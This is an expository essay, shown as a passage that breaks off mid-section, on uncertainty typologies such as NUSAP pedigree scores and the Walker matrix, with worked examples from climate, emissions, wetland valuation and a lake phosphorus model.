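# Uncertainty typologies (NUSAP, the Walker matrix and their relatives) and whether they can classify disagreements about AI risk

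## What uncertainty typologies are for

An uncertainty typology sorts the uncertainties in a piece of expert work into named kinds. Researchers in environmental science, risk analysis and policy analysis have proposed many, of which NUSAP and the Walker matrix are especially well known. NUSAP is a notation that attaches judgments of quality to a number. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Walker matrix, which sorts each uncertainty by where it sits in an analysis, how deep it is and what causes it. Both schemes developed through work on problems such as pollution and climate change, where governments often have to act before the science is settled. A further question is whether they can also show what two experts disagree about when they argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

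### Assessments, models and expert judgment

In policy, an assessment is expert work that gathers and judges knowledge for a decision. For example, a coastal city choosing how high to build a sea wall wants to know how far the water will rise. Walker and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Policymakers, scientists and stakeholders first try to agree on what the problem is. Analysts then work out what each available policy would lead to, and reviewers check the work. If the reviewers or policymakers find the framing wrong, or the results too uncertain or too value-laden, the process starts again. Otherwise the policymakers weigh the outcomes, choose a policy, and watch what happens.

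Most assessments rest on a model. Walker and colleagues use the word for any abstraction of the system under study, whether a computer program or a drawing of boxes joined by lines. For the sea wall, the drawing might run from emissions to warming, then to sea level, and then to flooded streets. Each line is a claim about cause and effect, and may represent anything from an established fact to a belief. The modeller also chooses which boxes to include. A model that leaves out ice sheets can't predict flooding caused by their melting, even if the code is well written.

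Analysts rarely have measurements for every part of a model. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to use statistics where they exist and fill the gaps with surrogate data (figures borrowed from a comparable case), further models and expert judgment. Meyer and Booker, in a handbook prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use "expert judgment" fairly strictly, to mean experts' answers to technical questions and the thinking that led to them, and only when both are gathered in a deliberate, structured way. An engineer's answers to a prepared series of questions about how often a valve sticks would count, but a casual remark on the same subject would not.

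Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, complained that in many studies of industrial risk the best available numbers "may simply be guesses collected from experts", and that modellers sometimes could check their results only against those of other models that also could not be tested. Their paper is an essay, not a survey, so it does not establish how common this was. But when a program combines guesses with measurements, its output does not show which inputs were guesses.

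Typologies exist largely to keep that difference in view. Walker and colleagues also wanted one because analysts were using different words for the same kind of uncertainty, and the same word for different kinds, so outsiders could hardly tell what a project's analysts had done. The group also hoped a common scheme would help a team decide where to spend its money, since a better model may improve the answer a great deal in one study but hardly at all in another whose main weakness is its inputs.

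### Epistemic uncertainty and variability

Walker and colleagues define uncertainty as any departure from complete, deterministic knowledge, which nobody ever has. Nearly every typology draws the same distinction within this broad definition, and a coin can illustrate it.

Even when everyone knows a coin is fair, nobody can say how the next toss will land. Another year of studying the coin would not help, because the chance of heads is already known to be one half. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from variation in the system itself, is called variability. Some authors call it aleatory or ontic uncertainty.

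If a coin is bent and nobody has tossed it yet, both the next toss and the chance of heads are unknown. Not knowing the chance of heads is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge, and tossing the coin reduces it. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. Two standard errors either way put the chance of heads somewhere between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 tosses and the same proportion of heads, the range shrinks to between 59% and 61%, but nobody can predict how the next toss will land.

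A gambler who knows a coin is bent, but not which way, would offer even odds on the first toss, as for a fair coin. So "one half" can express either precise knowledge of a chance or no knowledge of it. After ten heads in a row, though, the gambler should still say one half for the fair coin but not for the bent one.

Real cases usually mix variability with lack of knowledge. Walker and colleagues borrow an example about birth weights. Complete records for Washington, D.C. in 2000 would give the exact distribution, leaving only the variability from one baby to the next. Anyone writing in 2003 about babies born in 2020 faced that variability and also had to guess the distribution.

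The distinction matters in practice because research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but may not reduce variability. Walker and colleagues add two qualifications: research sometimes increases uncertainty by uncovering complications nobody suspected, and the line between the two kinds is often a matter of convenience and judgment. For example, a physicist with a fast camera and some knowledge of mechanics could predict some of the fair coin's tosses, which would show that part of what had been called variability was ignorance.

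### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty is a state of knowledge about a question, while disagreement is a relation between people, so either can occur without the other. Suppose two friends planning a picnic read that the chance of rain is 40%, and both believe it. They are uncertain about the weather but agree on the odds. By noon it is pouring, and neither has any doubt about the weather, but they disagree about what to do. One wants to go anyway and eat under an umbrella, and the other wants to stay at home.

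Assessments can easily confuse disagreement with uncertainty, because analysts often put the same question to several experts and treat the spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty. This is sometimes fair, but experts who learned from the same textbook may give nearly identical answers to a question about which nobody knows much. Experts may also give widely different answers about a matter they each understand well because they use a key word in different senses.

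### Four kinds of disagreement

A village arguing over the speed limit on its main road could easily have four disagreements at once, each about something different.

One villager says most drivers come through the village at more than 40 miles an hour, and another says hardly any do. This is a data disagreement, a dispute over what observers saw or would have seen. The council ought to be able to end it by measuring speeds with a speed counter for a fortnight.

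The same two people may accept the counter's figures and still disagree about what a lower limit would do. One expects it to slow the traffic, while the other expects drivers to cut through the back lanes, where children play. They have different models of how drivers respond. The standard prescription for a model disagreement is model comparison, which here means finding where the two models predict different things and then looking at villages that have already lowered their limit.

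A definitional disagreement is about what a term covers. Two neighbours may read the same police log, yet one reports two accidents on the road last year and the other reports fifteen. They differ because the first counts only collisions that injured someone. The disagreement may disappear if each describes what happened without using the word "accident".

Suppose the villagers have settled all of this and agree that the lower speed limit would add a minute to each journey and prevent one injury every two years. Some think that worthwhile and others don't. This is a value disagreement, about what matters and how much. More counting won't settle it, so they will have to negotiate.

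Sorting disputes this way helps people avoid paying for measurements that cannot resolve the point at issue. In *Patterns of Conflict About Risky Technologies*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1984) built a taxonomy of disputes from 162 real cases. They distinguished six levels between the purely factual and the purely value-laden, which suggests that disputes about technology seldom belong wholly to one side. They placed arguments about drugs and consumer products towards the factual end and arguments about nuclear power and genetic engineering towards the value end, and thought the right way to manage a conflict depended on where it fell.

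Definitions are also hard to separate from values. *Science, Values, & Risk* gives the example of counting deaths, where the choice of measure can make a technology look more or less dangerous. If each worker in a mine comes to dig twice as much coal while the same number of workers die each year, deaths per ton halve but deaths per worker stay the same. Whether the mine is safer depends on whose risk one has in mind, so a person who insists on one measure may be defending an interest as well as a definition.

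People in a dispute also have reasons to present one kind of disagreement as another. *Recasting Science* describes public decisions in which stakeholders use science to attack the options they dislike, and officials respond with procedures for settling the technical question. A dispute over values is then argued as if it were about data. The person classifying the disagreement may not be neutral either. *Definitions of conflict and the legitimation of resources* hypothesizes that environmental policy professionals define a conflict in ways that suit their employers and their professions. If so, an agency staffed by scientists will tend to attribute conflicts to a lack of scientific knowledge.

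Mazur (1981) encountered the same difficulty when considering the "science court", a proposed tribunal in which scientists on each side of a controversy would argue the factual part before neutral judges. He thought that this procedure, and probably any alternative, needed a referee who could separate factual claims from value claims. He was disturbed by how little anyone knew about whether a referee could do this. The adversaries are usually hostile to each other, and the referee has no power to make them cooperate.

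### Post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz, the philosophers of science who devised NUSAP, doubted that facts can be separated from values in the hardest policy questions. They used the term post-normal science for work on issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name plays on "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. Their main example was sea-level rise from a warming climate. Every link in the causal chain was highly uncertain, much of the world's built environment was at stake, and rebuilding takes so long that governments would have to start before the facts were known.

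They present the idea in a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis is "systems uncertainties", the difficulty of understanding or managing a complex whole rather than discovering a single fact. The vertical axis is "decision stakes", all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the various parties bring to the issue. Curves around the origin divide the space into three zones.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the quality of the work |
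|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Low; standard routines and statistics can handle it | Low and simple | Fellow researchers and the users of the results |
| Professional consultancy | Higher; the reliability of theories and information is in question, so it takes personal judgment | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Clients as well |
| Post-normal science | May border on ignorance, and extends to ethics | Purposes that conflict | Everyone with a stake in the issue |

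An issue reaches the outer zone when either attribute is high, so even a fairly simple technical question can fall there if the stakes are high enough. Funtowicz and Ravetz did not mean the outer zone to replace the inner ones. Chemists still have to measure the pollutant by ordinary methods.

The diagram affects how one interprets disagreement between experts. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that expecting two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant is as unrealistic as expecting two architects to produce the same design from one brief. Such disagreement bewilders a public that believes it is watching applied science, but Funtowicz and Ravetz regard it as inevitable and healthy. They may be right, but placing an issue on the diagram does not reveal what the two engineers disagree about. One may have better failure records, or they may disagree about how a fire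 spreads or how much danger a neighbour should have to accept.

For the outer zone they proposed an "extended peer community", in which people affected by the issue join the specialists in checking the evidence. They argued that this improves the knowledge as well as the politics. For example, local citizens were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease, a then-unknown tick-borne illness.

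The obvious criticism is that such people lack theoretical training and have interests to protect. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own, of which they are less aware. This works as an argument against leaving everything to the experts, but it does not show that the two sets of biases will correct each other. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that some participants treat scientists as hired guns and that others ignore any evidence against their case, and they ask whether such people belong in the community at all. They answer that traditional science always had members like these and that a shared commitment to integrity kept up the quality of the work, but in a bitter dispute each side suspects the other of lacking that commitment.

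Funtowicz, replying to a reader of a later short guide to the idea, accepted that some policy issues may have no solution. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, state the more modest aim of being able to "disagree well". To do that, people would at least have to know what they disagree about, and it is unclear whether they can learn this from an uncertainty typology. Walker and colleagues wrote from the modeller's point of view, and their matrix covers uncertainty about the results of an analysis but not the policymaker's uncertainty about how to value those results.

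A dispute involves at least two analysts, who may have different models. Wynne, in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, distinguished ordinary technical uncertainty from a subtler kind, which arises when people hold incompatible definitions of the system that produces the risk. One analyst may study a reactor, and another the reactor together with the company that runs it. Both could fill in a typology correctly, and the results might still not show why they reached opposite conclusions. Disagreements about AI risk often look like this. Can a scheme built to describe the uncertainty within one analysis be used to diagnose a dispute between analysts?

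## The NUSAP notation and pedigree scores

NUSAP is a shorthand for stating a quantity and how far to trust it. It has five entries, always in the same order: Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. Funtowicz and Ravetz designed it to address a problem they describe in *Indicators*. A scientist who tells a minister that a serious accident has a one-in-a-million chance should add many warnings about how uncertain that figure is. Including them all would make the advice unreadable, but leaving them out would claim more certainty than anyone has.

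### One number written out in full

Their example comes from the early debate about global warming. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, had used a computer model to forecast that the Earth would warm by between 1.6°C and 4.5°C over the following 40 years, and an article in *Nature* in 1987 had criticised the forecast. Funtowicz and Ravetz rewrote it like this:

3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2, 2, 3, 1)

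The numeral is 3 rather than 3.05, the exact midpoint of the forecast, because nobody knew the answer to a twentieth of a degree. A numeral need not be an exact number. The catalogue of uncertainty tools from the Dutch public health institute and its environmental assessment agency (RIVM/MNP, 2004) gives the example of "a million", which seldom means a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The choice of numeral also affects the arithmetic. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz point out in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (1992) that a million plus five is 1,000,005 at school, but in practice it is still a million unless someone has counted the million exactly.

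The unit is degrees Celsius, with the year 2030 attached. Dates matter especially for money, because a dollar bought more in 1983 than it does now.

The spread of ±50% runs from 1.5°C to 4.5°C, so the top of the range is three times the bottom. A spread of ±67% would make the top five times the bottom. For wider spreads, Costanza and colleagues prefer to write the factor itself, such as "factor of 10". Funtowicz and Ravetz cite Michael Thompson's work on deforestation in the Himalayas, where official estimates of how much firewood each person burned differed by a factor of 67.

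The fourth part, Assessment, is a qualitative judgment of the number, here "Low". Elsewhere it might be a word such as "optimistic", the significance level of a statistical test, or an estimate of systematic error. Funtowicz and Ravetz chose "Low" because they were judging how useful the forecast was for policy, and they thought even a more certain temperature would not have helped much while so little was known about what to do. Another scientist could agree with them about the climate and still write "High", and a reader who saw only the rating might mistake it for a judgment of the climate science.

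The pedigree, (2, 2, 3, 1), rates how the number was produced, with each digit scored from 0 to 4. The first digit rates theory, on a scale that rises from definitions through statistical processing, computational models and theory-based models to established theory. Funtowicz and Ravetz gave it a 2 because climate scientists had computational models but, in their view at the time, no effective theory behind them. The data also got a 2 because they were mostly calculated rather than measured. Peer acceptance got a 3 because *Nature* had mainly attacked the policy implications, not the number. The state of opinion in the field as a whole got a 1, meaning the field was still embryonic.

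### Inexactness, unreliability and the border with ignorance

Funtowicz and Ravetz match the last three entries to three sorts of uncertainty. Spread expresses inexactness, Assessment expresses unreliability, and Pedigree marks the "border with ignorance".

Bathroom scales can have all three kinds of uncertainty. If someone steps on them five times and the reading varies by half a pound, that is inexactness. If the scales always read four pounds too heavy, that is unreliability. Repeated weighing won't reveal it, though the owner may know from experience that scales of this make tend to read heavy. If the owner has never heard that some scales misread on thick carpet, that ignorance keeps them from allowing for the carpet in either figure.

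The carpet is the hard case, because it seems impossible to describe what one doesn't know. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer that "the boundless sea of ignorance has shores", which people can map from the land. They map these shores by recording which of the usual supports for a number are missing. A 2 for theory, for instance, means that there was a computational model but no adequate theory. This is a modest achievement, since it warns the reader that surprises are likely without indicating what they will be. The owner of the scales could record "never checked against another pair" and still not think of the carpet.

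### A pedigree matrix for emission data

Different kinds of information need different questions, so researchers have drawn up many pedigree matrices. RIVM/MNP reproduce one for emission data that Risbey and colleagues adapted in 2001 from earlier work by Ellis and colleagues. In substance it looks like this:

| Score | Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing wanted? | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
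|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exactly the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments and many direct measurements | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same quantity over a long period |
| 3 | A good fit | Field data, or a few direct measurements | A reliable, common method, or the best in a young field | Independent measurements of a close relative, over a shorter period |
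| 2 | Well correlated, but something else | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable, with limited agreement about reliability | Measurements that are not independent, or cover little |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses and rules of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

An emission factor is the amount of a pollutant released per unit of some activity, such as grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre driven. If a laboratory measures it on a test rig with excellent instruments and a well-established method, the factor would score well on method. It would score less well on proxy if cars on the road accelerate and brake differently from the car on the rig.

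Suppose several experts score a set of NOx emission factors, and their scores average 2.2 for proxy, 2.1 for empirical basis, 2.5 for method and 1.4 for validation. The mean is (2.2 + 2.1 + 2.5 + 1.4) / 4 = 2.05. Dividing this by 4, the highest possible score, gives 2.05 / 4 = 0.51, which NUSAP analysts call the strength of the parameter. (A parameter is a fixed number in a model or calculation.) The NOx factors are therefore about halfway up the scale and weakest on validation.

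Anyone who uses a pedigree matrix accepts its makers' view of what good knowledge is, because that view determines the order of the rows. The order can be controversial. In a matrix that Funtowicz and Ravetz made for official statistics, definitions that interested parties have negotiated score 4, while definitions based on science alone score 3. They reasoned that local interests and practical limits can make a strictly scientific definition unsuitable. A statistician who thinks that interested parties should be kept well away from definitions would reverse the two rows.

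### Radar and kite diagrams

Several experts usually score the same parameter, and analysts plot the results in one of two kinds of diagram. Both have an axis for each criterion, running from 0 at the centre to 4 at the tip. In a radar diagram, each expert's scores form a coloured outline and the average forms a black one. RIVM/MNP show an example in which six experts scored one parameter of an energy model.

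In a kite diagram, the lowest score on each criterion marks the edge of a green area, the highest score marks the edge of an amber area around it, and everything beyond is red. A large green area means that even the lowest scores were high, and a wide amber band means that the experts disagreed. Since one harsh expert can greatly shrink the green area, the diagram may also include a light green area drawn without the outlying low scores.

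RIVM/MNP like the kite because it avoids the controversial step of averaging the experts' opinions. But it doesn't quite capture the information from all the experts, though they say it does. Suppose two experts score a parameter on the four criteria. If one gives (1, 1, 3, 3) and the other (3, 3, 1, 1), they disagree about which aspects are weak. If they give (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3, 3), one simply thinks better of the whole parameter. The kite is the same in both cases, with green out to 1 and amber out to 3. Only the radar diagram distinguishes the two disagreements, and even that shows the scores without the reasons. RIVM/MNP sensibly advise analysts to ask each expert for a reason and write it down, and to check whether a wide disagreement comes from competing schools of thought.

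### The diagnostic diagram

A weak parameter matters only if it has much influence on the model's result. To find such parameters, analysts use a diagnostic diagram that plots each parameter's strength against its influence. They may measure influence by how far the result moves when the parameter changes, or by how much of the result's variance comes from that parameter.

Suppose a country's emissions are the sum of a figure for power stations, with a standard deviation of 10,000 tonnes, and a figure for lawnmowers, with a standard deviation of 2,000 tonnes. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. The variances are in the ratio 10² to 2², or 100 to 4, so the power stations account for about 96% of the total variance. The lawnmower figure may be little more than a guess, and an analyst who looked only at strength would spend the research budget on it, but correcting it would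 hardly change the total emissions figure.

Influence alone can mislead as well. If the power-station figure rests on good measurements of highly variable output, more research may not narrow it much. RIVM/MNP go further and say that for a strong parameter the uncertainty belongs to the system, not to our knowledge of it. The matrix doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a small sample of direct measurements already earns a 3 for empirical basis, and a larger sample might well reduce the spread. Parameters in the "danger zone", where influence is high and strength is low, need attention first.

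The two axes can't be entirely independent in practice, although RIVM/MNP describe them that way. Calculating a parameter's influence requires a spread, or at least a range, for its value, and where the pedigree is poor that range is often an expert's guess. If the guessed range is too narrow, the parameter will appear to have little influence. The diagram is therefore least trustworthy for parameters with poor pedigree, which is where analysts most want to use it.

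### From simple sums to large models

Analysts often measure influence with Monte Carlo analysis. A computer draws a value for each input from its stated distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the result varies.

The uncertainty of a total can depend heavily on how the errors in its entries are related. If an emissions inventory has 25 entries, each with a standard error of 10 tonnes, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is √25 × 10, or 50 tonnes. If the errors are perfectly correlated, perhaps because the entries share a faulty emission factor, it is 250 tonnes. RIVM/MNP list ignoring such correlations among the common pitfalls of Monte Carlo analysis, along with forgetting that the method assumes the model's structure is correct. Pedigree scores for the individual entries would not reveal either mistake.

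It is less clear whether NUSAP can handle complex models. RIVM/MNP listed as a weakness that it suits only simple calculations with few parameters, but doubted that any method could deal effectively with complicated ones. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, concluded from four case studies of varying complexity that NUSAP works meaningfully for complex models too.

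Both may have a point, because an analyst can make a complex model manageable by narrowing down which parameters to examine. With a model of 300 parameters, the analyst could vary each in turn, pick out the 40 that move the result most, and ask experts to score only those. The diagnostic diagram might then narrow the 40 to three or four, which a team with a limited budget could examine. But the experts would never look at the other 260, so they would have little chance to notice if someone had given one of those too narrow a range at the start. A cause that the modellers left out would not appear on the diagram either, although a related pedigree matrix rates the assumptions behind a model.

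### Calculating with grades

In 1992, Costanza and colleagues worked out rules for grading the result when graded numbers are added or multiplied. They scored each estimate from 0 to 4 on the quality of its model, the quality of its data and the degree to which other experts accepted it, then divided the total by 12 to get a grade between 0 and 1. This changed the fourth entry in the notation from a separate judgment about usefulness, such as "low", to a grade calculated directly from the pedigree.

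The sum of two numbers gets the average of their grades, weighted by the size of the numbers. Their product gets the lower of the two grades, on the principle that a result is only as reliable as its least reliable input. When one number is subtracted from another that is nearly equal, the grade instead falls by up to half, because the difference is much less reliable than either number. For example, subtracting 92 ± 1 from 95 ± 1 leaves 3 ± 2. If two independent methods reach nearly the same estimate, the grade of their average rises by up to half, because each estimate supports the other.

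They tried the rules on a study that valued an acre of Louisiana wetland in two ways. One method added up what people would pay for the wetland's benefits, such as shrimp and storm protection, and the other started from the solar energy the wetland captures.

| Element | Value (per acre per year, except as stated) | Spread | Pedigree | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection | $170 | ±20% | Calculated from parts | 0.6 |
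| Option and existence value | $500 | ±50% | (1, 0, 1) | 0.2 |
| Total by willingness to pay | $700 | ±40% | Calculated | 0.3 |
| Total by captured energy | $700 | ±25% | (3, 2, 1) | 0.5 |
| Average of the two methods | $700 | ±30% | Calculated | 0.6 |
| Discount rate | 5% | ±50% | (1, 3, 1) | 0.4 |
| Present value of an acre | $15,000 | ±80% | Calculated | 0.4 |

Option and existence value is what people would pay to be able to use the wetland later, or just to know that it is there. It makes up most of the first total and has by far the worst grade, so the weighted average drops to (170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 670, or 0.3. That seems right, but the original study had only question marks in that row, so readers couldn't see it. The discount rate, which converts future benefits into a present sum, then lowers the final figure. A funder could see from the table which numbers to improve first.

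The 0.6 grade for the average of the two methods is harder to accept. It is higher than the grade of either total because the totals agree and Costanza and colleagues treat them as completely independent. But the totals agree only because of the $500, the worst number in the table. Without it, the first method gives $170, about a quarter of the energy estimate. The original study's energy estimate was also already in print when someone filled in the $500. This does not show that anyone adjusted the figure to fit, but it makes the agreement much weaker evidence than agreement between two estimates made blind.

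### Whether ordinal scores can be averaged

Pedigree scores are ordinal, so they give an order but don't measure the gaps between ranks. Measurements from a controlled experiment rank above field data, which rank above modelled data. Averaging the scores treats these two steps as the same size, but nothing in the matrix suggests that they are.

For example, suppose parameter A scores (2, 2, 2, 2) and parameter B scores (4, 1, 1, 1). A has the higher mean, 2 against 1.75. If we renumber the scale as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, on the view that the top row is far better than the one below, the rows stay in the same order, but B now scores (7, 1, 1, 1) and its mean of 2.5 is higher than A's. The wording of the rows gives no reason to prefer one numbering to the other, so a ranking that depends on the choice gives no information about the parameters.

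Some comparisons don't depend on the size of the steps between scores. If one parameter scores at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, it is stronger whatever numbers the steps are given. The lowest score also stays the lowest. Averaging assumes equal steps and lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. The NOx factors in the earlier example have a strength of 0.51, but their validation score alone would give 1.4 / 4, or 0.35. Whether a good method should compensate for a lack of checking depends on what the number is for, but taking a mean fixes the answer in advance by giving every criterion the same weight.

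The warming forecast shows that an average can hide relevant information. Its first pedigree, (2, 2, 3, 1), adds up to 8 out of a possible 16, or 0.5. Costanza and colleagues rescored the forecast on their three criteria and got (2, 2, 2), which also gives 0.5. But the first pedigree showed that researchers in an embryonic field had largely accepted the number, which might make a careful reader more suspicious of it. The second loses this information because it reduces acceptance to a single middling score.

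Funtowicz and Ravetz had a precedent for adding coarse scores in the Apgar index, in which a midwife or doctor rates a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs and adds up the ratings. The steps between Apgar ratings are no more equal than those in a pedigree matrix, but doctors can check whether babies with low totals do worse. Researchers could check pedigree scores in a similar way, by grading old estimates of quantities that others later measured well and seeing whether the low-graded ones were further from the truth. Without such a check, the mean pedigree score is only a convenient summary. Costanza and colleagues similarly call their grade "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity" and warn against building elaborate mathematics on it.

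An average is still useful for first sorting a long list of parameters. A cautious analyst would then repeat the sorting using each parameter's lowest score instead, and with one or two different spacings between scores. If the same parameters fall in the danger zone each time, averaging has not distorted the sorting.

### Turning scores into uncertainty factors

The arithmetic goes a step further in life-cycle inventories, which list what a product takes from the environment and releases into it, from mining to disposal. An inventory may have thousands of entries, many borrowed from other factories, countries or years. Practitioners commonly score each entry from 1 (best) to 5 on the reliability of its source, the completeness of the sample, and how well the data match the time, place and technology in question. They then look up an uncertainty factor for each score and combine the factors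 into a spread for that entry.

Say a factory's electricity use is 100 kilowatt-hours per product, but the figure is old and comes from another country. Suppose the age carries a factor of 1.2 and the location a factor of 1.1. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The usual rule takes the logarithm of each factor, squares them, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back:

exp(√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.1)²)) ≈ 1.23

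Dividing and multiplying by 1.23 gives a range from 81 to 123 kilowatt-hours. A real inventory would also include factors for the other criteria and for the basic variability of the quantity.

Every entry now has a spread, so a Monte Carlo analysis can be run on the whole inventory. But the rule relies on assumptions that the scores alone do not justify. It treats the errors from age and location as independent. It assumes that ten-year-old data need the same factor whether they concern cement, which may have changed little, or solar panels, which have changed a great deal. It also assumes that the error is equally likely to go either way in proportional terms. If factories generally become more efficient, however, old figures will mostly be too high, and the estimate should be lowered, not just given a wider range.

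The conversion also undoes the distinction that NUSAP started with. Costanza and colleagues illustrate spread and grade with a marksman whose sights are faulty. The shots land close together but well away from the bullseye, so the spread is small and the grade should be low. The authors insist that the two are quite independent. A rule that widens the spread when the pedigree is poor assumes a fixed link between them, and it turns a warning about ignorance into a statement of inexactness. Researchers could justify particular factors by comparing old or borrowed figures with good local ones, but each factor would hold only for the kinds of data compared.

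### What a pedigree score measures

Pedigree scores describe how people produced a piece of knowledge, not whether it is true. An educated guess can be exactly right, and Funtowicz and Ravetz note that even accepted physical constants may be revised in ways nobody could have predicted. RIVM/MNP also warn against reading a low score as a sign of bad science, a habit they call "physics-envy", because some subjects don't allow controlled experiments, however good the researchers are.

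The scores are even less informative about why two people disagree. Two engineers advising the coastal city on its sea wall might both give the estimate of melting ice 1 out of 4 on every criterion, yet disagree about how to treat a risk that neither understands well. One concludes that the city should build high because the estimate could be far too low, and the other that it should wait for better evidence before spending the money.

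Conversely, Thompson found that everyone in the Himalayan debate agreed that deforestation was serious, even though the firewood estimates differed by a factor of 67. Pedigree scores would have shown how poor the estimates were, but nobody needed better ones to agree that there was a problem.

Pedigree scores are more useful when two analysts score the same inputs separately and differ on only one. If one engineer gives the historical tide records a 4 as a proxy for future sea level and the other gives them a 1, they at least know which input to discuss. The first engineer may have seen better records, or the two may have different models of the sea, with the first expecting it to keep behaving as it has in the past. They would have to ask each other to find out which explanation is right.

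## The Walker matrix: location, level and nature

The Walker matrix is a table for listing all the uncertainties in a model-based study, whereas a pedigree score rates how well people produced one piece of knowledge. The matrix includes uncertainties with no number to score, such as doubt about what the model should cover. Walker and colleagues, seven researchers at Dutch and Danish institutions, built it from earlier typologies. Some dealt only with where in a model an uncertainty arose, some treated all uncertainty as error, and some confused how deep an uncertainty was with its cause. The matrix separates these questions by giving each uncertainty a location, a level and a nature.

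Walker and his colleagues count any departure from complete determinism as uncertainty, so the matrix has to cover everything from the next toss of a fair coin to matters nobody has studied.

### A small lake model

An invented example makes the categories easier to follow. Algae turn a lake green every summer because phosphorus from nearby farms feeds them. The council is considering a limit on fertiliser, and its analyst uses a model with one equation:

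phosphorus concentration = load / (flow + settling)

The load is the phosphorus that enters the lake in a year, and the flow is the water that passes through in that time. Some phosphorus also sinks to the bottom, and the analyst expresses this as the volume of water that settling would clear of phosphorus in a year. With a load of 1,000 kilograms, a flow of 10 million cubic metres and settling equivalent to another 10 million, the concentration is 1,000 kilograms divided by 20 million cubic metres, or 50 micrograms per litre. The fertiliser limit would cut the load to 600 kilograms and the concentration to 30 micrograms per litre.

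### Where an uncertainty sits

Walker and colleagues call the first location "context", which covers the boundary of the system and the framing of the question. The lake model covers only the lake, so if the real complaint is about fish dying in the river downstream, even a perfect version would address the wrong problem. Walker and colleagues noted that people increasingly accused experts of framing problems to suit their own values or the tools they had. They advised analysts to involve stakeholders from the start and to work through any reasonable alternative framings.

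Uncertainty about the model itself has two locations. Model structure uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and relationships, for example whether phosphorus stays in the mud once it has sunk, as the lake equation assumes. Several structures may be plausible, or none may be adequate. Model technical uncertainty comes from faults in software or hardware, such as a mistyped formula or the bug in an early Pentium processor that produced errors in a broad range of calculations.

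Inputs also come in two kinds. Driving forces are outside influences that change the system. The council controls one of them, the fertiliser limit, but not the rain or the price of milk. System data, such as the measured load, describe the lake as it is now.

Parameters are the constants in a model. Some, such as π, are exact, and others, such as the strength of gravity at a given place, are so well measured that analysts can treat them as exact. An analyst may also choose a value from past experience, and must then estimate its uncertainty from experience too. The remaining parameters, such as the settling figure for the lake, need calibration, which means adjusting them until the model reproduces past measurements.

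The last location is the model outcome, where all the other uncertainties accumulate. An analyst who knew the true concentration could compare it with the prediction, but most policy models describe situations that don't exist yet.

Calibration can hide a mistake in a model's structure. Suppose the mud releases 500 kilograms of phosphorus a year, and settling is worth 20 million cubic metres, not 10 million. The concentration is then (1,000 + 500) / (10 + 20), which is again 50, so both versions fit today's lake. But with the fertiliser limit in place, the original version predicts 600 / 20, or 30, and the version with the mud predicts 1,100 / 30, or about 37.

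More generally, Walker and colleagues note that a simple model may fit the data badly because its structure is wrong, while a complicated one may fit well even though the data hardly determine its parameters. Adding parameters can therefore make the predictions more uncertain. Testing the model on different data may reveal this. For the lake, data from a year when the farms used little fertiliser would help.

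Location also depends on how the analyst has written the model. An analyst using the short equation would enter the mud under model structure, because the equation has no term for it, while one using the longer equation would enter it under parameters, as a release of unknown size. Both have the same doubt about the mud, so comparing their matrices would be misleading unless they also compared their equations.

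### How deep an uncertainty goes

The levels run from determinism, where we know everything exactly, to total ignorance, where we don't even know that we don't know. The three levels in between, statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance, each have a column in the matrix. The extremes don't, because we never reach determinism and couldn't list the things we are totally ignorant of.

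Statistical uncertainty is any uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, gives an example from his early work for New York's fire department. His team used alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of the calls from each street alarm box in the Bronx would be for building fires. They predicted less than 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the two boxes sent about the same number of alarms, but the first had no building fires and the second had 25, of which 12 were serious. Nobody could know what the next alarm would be, but the odds were good enough to plan with, and the department began sending fewer fire crews to boxes like the first.

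Measurement error also counts as statistical in the Walker matrix, whether the readings are scattered or all too high. In NUSAP, scattered readings come under inexactness and consistently high ones under unreliability, so the Walker matrix is coarser here. Bathroom scales that vary by half a pound and scales that always read four pounds too heavy would go in the same column.

With scenario uncertainty, the analyst can describe several things that might happen but doesn't understand the causes well enough to say how probable each one is. For example, farmers around the lake might keep growing wheat or switch to dairy cows, and the analyst can calculate the phosphorus in each case. A scenario has to be plausible and internally consistent, but it isn't a forecast. As Walker pointed out, nobody knows what proportion of the possible futures the chosen scenarios cover, so a policy that works in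 every scenario may still fail.

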